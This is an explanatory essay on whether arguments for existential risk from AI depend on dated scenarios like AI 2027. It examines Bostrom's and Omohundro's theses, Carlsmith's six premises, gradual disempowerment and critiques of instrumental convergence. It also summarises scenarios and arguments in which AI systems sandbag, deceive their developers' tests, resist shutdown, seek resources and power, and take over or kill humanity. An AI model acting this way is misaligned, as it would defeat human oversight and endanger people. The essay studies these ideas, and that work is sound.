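# Does the argument for existential risk from AI depend on dated scenarios such as AI 2027?

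## The general argument and the dated story

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers and writers think that artificial intelligence (AI) poses one. Some of them argue in general terms, without naming a year, that AI much more capable than people would probably end in catastrophe. Others tell a detailed story of how events might unfold, dated to the month. The best-known of these scenarios is *AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025. If 2027 passes without the events in the story, people will want to know how much that weakens the general argument.

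A few terms recur in both kinds of writing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Misalignment is when an AI's goals differ from those its developers intended. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability that happens when AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up the research further.

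People disagree about where to draw these lines. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that definitions based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask what a system can do, such as whether it can automate much of research and development or work alone for long stretches. Two forecasters may therefore give different years for "AGI" only because they define it differently.

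The general argument for existential risk from AI is roughly as follows. Several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Developers can't write goals directly into such systems, and they have no reliable way to check which goals training produced. Almost any wrong goals would give an AI reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off or retraining it. If the AI were also far more capable than the people opposing it, it would probably get its way, and humanity would lose control of its future or die out. Critics dispute every step. None of the steps includes a date or a detailed course of events, but the argument does require very capable AI to arrive before anyone learns how to give it goals reliably.

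### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story that starts in mid-2025 and has two endings, in one of which almost everyone dies in 2030. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a lower-effort scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, produced the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. The group publishes as the AI Futures Project.

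The team drafted the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, drafted that, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-played simulations of a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people. They published forecasts alongside the story, covering timelines, the speed of progress after AI automates coding, computing power, security, and the goals that AI systems might acquire.

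The story's dates did not come from the timeline forecast. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so the team made few such changes, and the forecast was mainly a way to set out their reasoning. The plot matched Kokotajlo's median year (the year by which he thought the event as likely as not to have happened) when the writing began, but his median had moved somewhat later by publication. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that 2027 had been their modal year, the most likely one, and that their medians were later. The year in the title was therefore a real forecast, but the team kept it partly because changing it would have taken so much rewriting.

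*AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", while Kokotajlo wrote in his launch post that he hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to be useful. Lifland's account to AXRP makes the two compatible. He and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the large matters, such as the timeline, misalignment and the government's involvement. They then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable. For example, they thought the specific goals they gave the AI were perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

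The plot of AI 2027 depends on AI that does AI research. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and uses each to speed up work on the next. AI 2027 measures the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September. AI 2027 attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to extra computing power, so overall progress speeds up by less. Bottlenecks also limit the gains from adding AI workers. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast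 as it would be without AI.

Four milestones mark the way from automated coding to superintelligence.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual work of AI research | August 2027 |
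| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

AI 2027 spaces its milestones by estimating how long each step would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortening that estimate by the speed-up expected from AI. The results have wide error bars. AI 2027 describes everything after 2026 as much less grounded than the earlier part, and says the progress it places in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

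In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which keeps its leading company within a few months of OpenBrain and leaves less room for caution. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks, and its trainers could tell honest claims from merely plausible ones only in the narrow range of cases they could check, so its goals have drifted from the written specification. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The evidence against it is suggestive but not conclusive. For instance, adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks, which would make sense if it had been underperforming deliberately. In October someone leaks a memo about the apparent misalignment to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company and government representatives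 has to decide whether to keep using the model.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of senior officials. In 2028, AIs begin directing a vast build-up of robots and factories. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, then arrange a sham peace between their countries and merge into a single successor, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Before then, people who warned of disaster are ridiculed because their predictions have not come true.

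In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, brings in outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. It goes back to less capable systems whose reasoning people can read, and builds more capable ones from there. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and this time it is aligned. Humanity survives and prospers, though a very small group of people controls the AI.

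The AI 2027 team first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. The slowdown ending was their best guess at how humans might keep control from the same starting point, and they said they did not recommend it as a plan. According to Lifland, they also tried to write a happy ending that would still work if solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but they could not make the geopolitics believable. The AI Futures Project has since changed one of the premises. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, because by the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be contending for the lead.

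### A book that contains both

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, combines a general argument with a story. Yudkowsky has argued for almost two decades that AI smarter than humans would be fatal, and Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the problem. Their central claim, according to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* in The Argument, is that life on Earth will end if the major AI companies build what they are now trying to build. In a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander divided the book into three parts: the basic case for the danger, a story of how disaster might happen, and a discussion of what to do.

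The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model named Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Galvanic gives Sable a large set of mathematics problems, and the plot later includes a global pandemic in several waves. These details are easy to change. A 40-minute video version simplified or cut several plot points and brought Sable's abilities closer to those of current systems, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

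Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that their story "isn't a prediction". Each choice in the plot may look plausible, they say, but a few such choices are enough to make the whole path very unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to foresee than the route, because many routes lead to it. They explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they set the story in the near future because that is easier to write, and they say they are uncertain when such a situation might arise. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they add that they deliberately chose a slow and comprehensible version of events.

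They also sketch other ways the story could begin. In one, progress with large language models stalls, people declare that the bubble has burst, and researchers tinker for another decade before somebody finds the missing algorithm. In another, no breakthrough ever comes, and AI gradually spreads through the economy until it could push humans aside. They say the general arguments of Part I "are what ultimately carry the case".

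This disclaimer protects the book from being refuted by a missed date. But if the Sable story is one path out of a great many, it is no evidence that nearly all the paths end badly, which is the claim that needs support. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and complains that it relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and, for one whole part, fiction. Since the book's conclusion does not rest on the fiction, that complaint does it little damage, but the complaint about vague theory weakens it considerably if it is right.

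### Three separate questions

Someone who asks whether *AI 2027* is "right" may be asking whether the general argument is sound, whether the dates are right, or whether readers can tell the argument and the dates apart. Each question needs different evidence. Assessing the argument takes analysis and experiments on how AI systems behave. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the soundness of its argument. Forecasters can assess the dates, which can eventually be checked against events. Research in psychology and media studies can examine whether readers confuse the argument with the dates, which they could do even if the argument were sound and the dates exact.

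The plots help show that whether the argument is sound is a separate question from whether the dates are right. The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to the committee's vote, and superintelligence arrives only about four months later in one than in the other. Almost everyone dies in one ending and humanity flourishes in the other, so even perfect dates would not settle whether catastrophe follows. Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine a ten-year stall and still expect catastrophe.

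The general argument and the dated story are not entirely separate, however. Much of the danger in *AI 2027* comes from haste, because the committee has only weak evidence and, with a rival two months behind, no time to gather more. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that if the superhuman coder came later than March 2027, they would expect the later steps to take longer too, since the delay would suggest that such steps are harder than they had assumed. On their model, a later start would probably also mean slower progress afterwards, which people could perhaps manage better.

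AI 2027 forecasts a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027, so as of October 2026 its main forecast has not yet been tested. Readers can already compare its chapters on 2025 and much of 2026 with what happened.

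## The argument without a date, premise by premise

The general argument for existential risk from AI goes back to the 1960s, and its earliest well-known version included a forecast. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

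Good opens the paper by saying that human survival depends on the "early construction" of such a machine, so the delay that later writers hoped for would have worried him. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that the website SuperintelligenceRecord lists as closed and incorrect in its entry *I. J. Good*. But the step from machine design to an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on that forecast, and people still make the argument in nearly the same form.

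### Goals and means

Good did not explain why a machine might fail to be docile. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, did so in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, he told a conference workshop in March 2008, in a talk later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Being switched off is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard, so the robot would act to prevent it. It would also have reason to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources, since more of almost anything would help it play more or better chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, while very smart people kept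 disputing it.

Part of Omohundro's case comes from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, using up fuel and gaining nothing, and other agents could charge it a small fee for each move. An AI that can rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws before anyone exploited them. If it removed them all, it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory, with a consistent ranking of outcomes that it tries to protect from change.

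In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument more cautiously. He pointed out that an agent that never expects to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs. He also divided the argument into two theses that people often treat as one.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His example is a brilliant AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Being good at planning would not make it give up that goal. The thesis implies that a very clever machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. But it concerns only what is possible, not how likely developers are to end up with a machine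 whose goals are bad for people.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would, in a wide range of situations, find the same intermediate aims useful. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can give an AI a reason to acquire resources. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but if acquiring resources had no downside for the AI and it had nothing better to do, it would keep acquiring them to run more checks.

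Those conditions matter because Bostrom doesn't claim that every AI would try to acquire all the resources it could. An agent may find the effort not worth it if it lacks the technology to gather resources easily or faces rivals of similar power. His clearest case is a superintelligence with no serious opposition.

Neither thesis includes a date. Both depend on how capable the AI is compared with everyone else, and on what people know how to do by the time it exists. Omohundro wrote that the tendencies he described appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so people might learn to counteract them. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. Thirty years of good research could make that engineering judgement false.

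### Carlsmith's six premises

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extended the argument and brought it to a much larger audience. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reduced it to a short list of claims in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and assigned a probability to each, which Bostrom had not done. His argument covers the period up to 2070.

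Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and it can predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it gained computing power or someone switched it off. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar below superintelligence and below many definitions of AGI, so a system can qualify even if it is worse than people at many things.

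| Premise | What it claims | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to use | 40% |
| Serious harm | Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
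| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The deadline applies to the whole sequence of premises, and each probability after the one for feasibility is conditional on all the premises above it being true. For instance, Carlsmith gives disempowerment a 40% probability in a world where AI has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage.

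Only the feasibility premise is mainly a forecast of AI progress, and Carlsmith spent about a page on it. He cited a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which gave more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. He also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median for the first publicly known AGI was then 2038, and a 2017 survey of AI researchers, who gave inconsistent answers. Their median probability that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording, but for the full automation of labour by the same year it was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith settled on 65%, said he could imagine going somewhat lower, and told readers with other forecasts to use their own number.

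He gives the premise about incentives 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for much of what people want AI to do. The other 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems, none of which plans in the relevant sense, could do the same work.

Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40%, partly because the premise is a comparison. Unsafe systems must be easier to build than safe ones and still be tempting to use, even though developers would be testing for this problem and would face lawsuits and public anger if they got it wrong. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safer than it is, but Carlsmith considered this a fairly specific behaviour and was unsure how common it would be. Developers could also know the risk and use the system anyway, because it was profitable or because a competitor was about to use one.

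For serious harm and disempowerment, the main question is whether people would correct the problem in time. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the danger, before any failure on the scale of a trillion dollars. He thought that even after such a failure, humanity would more likely than not keep control. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage Hurricane Katrina caused, and damage on that scale is far short of humanity losing power. An AI seeking power would need computing resources, money, secrecy and people or machines to act for it, and each of these needs gives its opponents a chance to stop it.

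The multiplication is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith held the number lightly. Trying low and high values for each premise moved the answer between roughly 1% and 40%, and his own central estimate wandered between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, leaving the original figures for the premises in place.

If APS systems are certain to become feasible, the first factor is 1 and the product rises to about 8%, an increase of less than three percentage points. Setting alignment difficulty to 1 instead, and leaving feasibility at 65%, would raise it to nearly 13%. Carlsmith's appendix contains a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is about 4.6%, or 7% if feasibility is certain. In both versions, a worried reader and a relaxed one will disagree mostly about what happens after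 the technology exists.

A sceptic about timelines could correctly reply that the first factor can fall as well as rise. At 10%, the lowest value that didn't strike Carlsmith as "weirdly confident", the product is under 1%, but that is only the risk by 2070. A sceptic who expects APS systems in 2150 has not yet given any reason to think they will be harmless, so the 8% is still open to argument. Carlsmith says his main arguments don't need the systems to arrive in any particular period. He chose 2070 to keep in mind that he and many of his readers should live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) goes further when it restates his premises, listing timelines under "preconditions", separately from its claims about misalignment and power-seeking, and requiring only that development happen in the "not-too-distant future".

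### How the date gets back in

The calculation with feasibility at 100% wrongly holds the other five numbers fixed. Carlsmith's reasons for the 40% on alignment difficulty include a bracketed remark that "50 years is a long time to make progress". Someone who expects APS systems in two years can't use that 40%, because it already allows for decades of research.

Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that APS systems first become feasible in year *t*, and let *r*(*t*) be the probability of catastrophe if they do. The total risk, with no deadline, is the sum of *p*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) over all years. If *r* is the same in every year, and the technology arrives eventually, a different forecast changes when the catastrophe would happen but not how likely it is. If *r* falls over time because people use the years to prepare, an earlier date makes catastrophe more likely as well as sooner.

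An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. It puts the probability of alignment difficulty at 60% if the systems arrive within a few years and 20% if they arrive after several decades of serious research. It treats feasibility as certain and keeps Carlsmith's figures for everything else. The risk is then about 12% in the early case and 4% in the late one. Nobody has measured how fast the probability of alignment difficulty falls over time, or even established that it does. But on assumptions like these, the date affects the risk more through the alignment premise than through the feasibility premise, since treating feasibility as certain only raises the risk from 5% to 8%.

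Preparation affects the later premises too. In Carlsmith's account, serious harm requires that people fail to respond adequately to warning shots, and disempowerment requires that they fail again after a disaster. Laws, monitoring and international agreements help in both cases if they are already in place, but they take years to establish.

How long people have to prepare depends on the speed of AI progress as well as the arrival date. If AI capability rises very quickly, perhaps because AI does more and more of the research, Carlsmith expects people to have less time to learn from failures, and a company or an AI system a few months ahead would have a larger absolute advantage. Fast progress in 2060 could leave less time to react than slow progress in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect slower progress after a late start, but that expectation comes from their model and doesn't follow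 from the six premises.

Timing has two smaller effects, which work in different directions. Carlsmith notes in a parenthesis that dangerous systems that arrive soon would probably resemble the ones researchers can already study, so researchers could learn more about them from present experiments. In that respect, an early date could make the problem easier. But if APS systems became feasible only in 2069, hardly any time would remain for the other steps to happen by the 2070 deadline, so Carlsmith says a later deadline would raise his numbers.

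The premises don't require the month-by-month plot of *AI 2027*, but they do require the capability to come before the means of controlling it. Carlsmith was uneasy about how much his argument specifies. It struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he had a sense that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. But he also pointed out that catastrophe could come without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

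### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares would find 5% or 10% far too low, partly because they don't think the outcome depends much on how the intermediate steps go. *Resources for Introduction*, the online supplement to the opening of their book, uses the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". The hard calls are when superintelligence arrives and how it gains power. They consider it an easy call that superintelligence ends in disaster if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. Their alternative to the Sable story, in which the boom stalls, fits this distinction because the delay changes the date and the route but not the ending.

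The end of a process is sometimes easier to foresee than its path. A cup of hot coffee left on a table will cool to room temperature. Nobody could predict the path of a single molecule in the cup, and predicting the minute at which the coffee stops being pleasant to drink would take some measuring. The endpoint is easy to predict because almost every starting state leads to it and people have seen it happen countless times. The forecast also depends on nobody interfering, for example by putting the cup in a microwave.

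According to the instrumental convergence thesis, nearly all final goals make resources and self-preservation useful. If so, a forecaster can expect an AI to want both without knowing its final goal. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Bostrom separates what we can predict from what we can't. He says we can predict that a superintelligence would pursue these convergent aims, but "not the specific actions" by which it would do so. The thesis implies that an AI would try to get resources, but a forecast of catastrophe also requires that it succeed.

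The AI case has no track record, since nobody has seen a superintelligence arrive. Writers rely on analogies instead, most often to chimpanzees, whose fate humans control because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. People also have a good deal of influence over how they train AI, whereas chimpanzees had none over how humans evolved.

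Interference is harder to judge. People do act on warnings, and Carlsmith lists technologies that they have held back from. Accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back nuclear power, and governments and scientists have largely refused to clone humans. But an outcome can be easy to foresee even when someone is trying to prevent it. If a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster, any spectator can name the winner without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves, because the gap in skill is too large for the beginner's efforts to change the result. If an AI were that much better than all of humanity at everything that matters in a conflict, and its goals were incompatible with human survival, the outcome would also be easy to predict.

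Both conditions depend on the route. The size of the AI's advantage when its goals first conflict with people's depends on how fast capability rose, how many similar systems exist and whether some of them are on the human side. Whether its goals are wrong depends on what researchers learned beforehand. The easy call is therefore conditional, and judging how likely its conditions are to come true is a hard call about research, business and politics. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that nearly every route at present leads to both conditions, but the distinction between easy and hard calls doesn't support that claim.

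Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, raises a more general doubt. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes him on "how quickly uncertainty accumulates" when one tries to predict a series of events, until events far enough ahead become too uncertain to compute. Lawrence was arguing that this limits how intelligent any machine could be, since even a very good planner can't predict far ahead. The same limit applies to human forecasters. Some long-range forecasts are still possible, because errors about details can cancel out or cease to matter. A meteorologist who has no idea whether it will rain in Chicago on a given day next January still knows that January there will be colder than July. But meteorologists can rely on long records of the seasons, which their forecasts don't affect. AI forecasters have no comparable record, and publishing their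 forecasts may change what happens.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

In *AI 2027* and the story of Sable, one AI system, or a small group of them, schemes its way to power. Carlsmith's version of the argument requires neither such a plot nor an intelligence explosion. He put less weight than earlier writers on AI improving itself and on a single actor coming to dominate the world. His disempowerment premise concerns power-seeking "in aggregate", which means many different systems could together disempower humanity over a long time, partly by peaceful means such as selling useful services.

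Other writers drop the power-seeking premise as well. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risks, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, AI causes a series of smaller harms that interact and weaken a society's ability to recover, until a further shock that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, applies the same division to what it calls systemic risks. These arise from how AI fits into economies, governments and the media, and "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". Examples include power concentrating in the hands of whoever controls AI, people losing the means to tell truth from fiction, and people relying on AI for thinking until they can no longer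 do without it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, gives a mechanism for the slow version. States and companies have looked after people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI can do the work and, in time, make more of the decisions, institutions will need people less and face less pressure to serve human interests. Each decision to replace a person with a machine may make sense for whoever makes it, and a company or country that refused would fall behind. People could lose most of their influence over the future without any AI having planned it and without the loss happening on any particular date.

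This version of the argument does not require alignment to be difficult in Carlsmith's sense, since every system might do just what its owner asked. It assumes instead that institutions serve people only as long as they depend on those people. That assumption is open to doubt, because many countries support pensioners and disabled people who will never work again. A defender of the argument would point out that the people who vote for this support are still economically necessary themselves.

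Gradual disempowerment also changes the effect of having more time. With a sudden takeover, extra years before the technology arrives mostly help, because researchers can use them. With gradual disempowerment, a slow transition gives people longer to notice what is happening and pass laws against it, but also longer to become dependent, and they may never feel that there is an emergency. Which effect would be larger is an open question.

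The weakest step is the one from serious harm to permanent harm. Grey and Segerie distinguish existential risks from catastrophes, which may affect a tenth of the world's population or more but allow eventual recovery. They class several of the accumulative harms as recoverable, including mass unemployment and the failure of democratic institutions under floods of disinformation. Such damage is existential only if it at some point becomes impossible to reverse, for instance because AI systems or a small group of people control everything needed to reverse it.

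## Objections that would hold whatever the date

Many critics of the general argument would be no more convinced if superintelligence arrived in December 2027, as in *AI 2027*. They doubt that AI would seek power, that it could improve itself without limit, or that it could defeat people trying to stop it.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways humanity might survive, which are useful for sorting these doubts. AI might never become that powerful, either because the science is too hard (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). If it does, its goals might give it no reason to destroy people ("alignment"), or people might reliably detect and disable any system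 that tried ("oversight").

In this argument, "extremely powerful" means able to threaten humanity's survival. Alignment is a weaker condition than the word suggests, since an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would count as aligned. The argument covers the next few thousand years, so a forecast that turns out to be ten or fifty years early makes almost no difference to the first premise.

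Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so they multiply the chances of failure:

The probability of destruction is the product of four probabilities: that there is no technical plateau; that there is no ban, given no technical plateau; that alignment fails, given neither a plateau nor a ban; and that oversight fails, given that everything else has failed.

They work this out for several imaginary forecasters. The middle columns give the chance that each safeguard works if the earlier ones have failed.

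| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work in that case.

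Each probability in the formula is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed, so the formula doesn't require the safeguards to be independent. But the people who supply the numbers may forget this condition. Suppose the moderate optimist gives oversight 50% because monitoring works in half of the futures she can imagine. In the futures where alignment has failed, AI has probably fooled its developers' tests, and monitoring would rely on similar tests. If oversight works in only 20% of those futures, the risk rises from 6.25% to 10%. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four safeguards as structurally independent, but they later concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. An AI in conflict with people is harder both to align and to control. Dependence can also lower the risk, for example if an early and visible failure of alignment frightens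 governments into a ban.

Cappelen and colleagues say their approach requires sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. A sceptic who thinks that a hostile and unsupervised AI would probably still fail to destroy humanity can add a fifth safeguard to the paper's list of four. Cappelen and colleagues allow for such additions. If each of the five safeguards has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is about 3%. The calculation is a good way to find out where two people disagree, but the resulting risk depends partly on how many safeguards they divide the question into.

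### From having goals to seeking power

Bostrom moved quickly from the claim that certain means, such as resources, would help with almost any goal to the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this step needs its own argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The case for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim. Although hardly anyone tries to rule the world, a wide range of agents would have to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

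Most people don't try to seize power, which shows a gap in the argument for existential risk from AI. But people's restraint comes from values they acquired through evolution and upbringing, and the dispute is about whether training gives AI anything similar. A small proportion of power-seeking AIs could also be enough to cause a catastrophe, since a few people have tried to conquer the world and done enormous damage.

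According to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, accepts that agents with different final goals would share some intermediate aims but doubts that power is one of them. Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to get what you want at no cost, then every agent has a use for it, but we learn nothing about AI from saying so.

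Tarsney tries to find a version that is neither empty nor false. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by choosing them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probability. He measures the agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and the range of probabilities it can give them.

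On these assumptions, he proves that a random agent is more likely to take one choice than another if the first leaves open everything the second does and something more. If the choice widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is practically certain to take it and will give something up or take some risk to do so. Survival leaves more open than destruction, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, as a destroyed one must, or do something else.

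Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent will do. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one option might let the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that would be happy with nine of the ten prefers the first option, because ruling out the bad outcome makes it certain to be satisfied instead of about 92% certain. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second, because it gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of about 11%. Which option gives more useful power depends on the agent's goals, which the forecaster doesn't know.

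The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Almost every agent in Tarsney's model would find that tempting, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to try. The theorems predict much less in a world of many competing powers, where no agent can hope for anything close to absolute power. They therefore support the fear of a single dominant superintelligence better than they support a general expectation that AI agents will grab power.

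Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI will have random goals, and he isn't sure that alignment will be hard. He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict starts when they want different things and won't give way.

Cappelen and colleagues expect that kind of conflict with AI, partly because its goals won't be random. Companies want AI workers that promote the company's success, often at a competitor's expense, so they will train systems to pursue long-term goals against other people's interests. AI systems and people would also compete for energy and materials, and over who controls the AI. Building a harmless AI wouldn't end the danger, because if it flew off into space, researchers would then build one they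 could use.

### How wrong the goals would have to be

Thorstad observes that an AI would be misaligned if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, but nobody would need to worry about it. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about people losing power, or one that values something else so highly that this concern hardly matters.

Supporters of the argument often cite cases in which AI learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one system for the height of the top of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to stand the red brick on end. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials.

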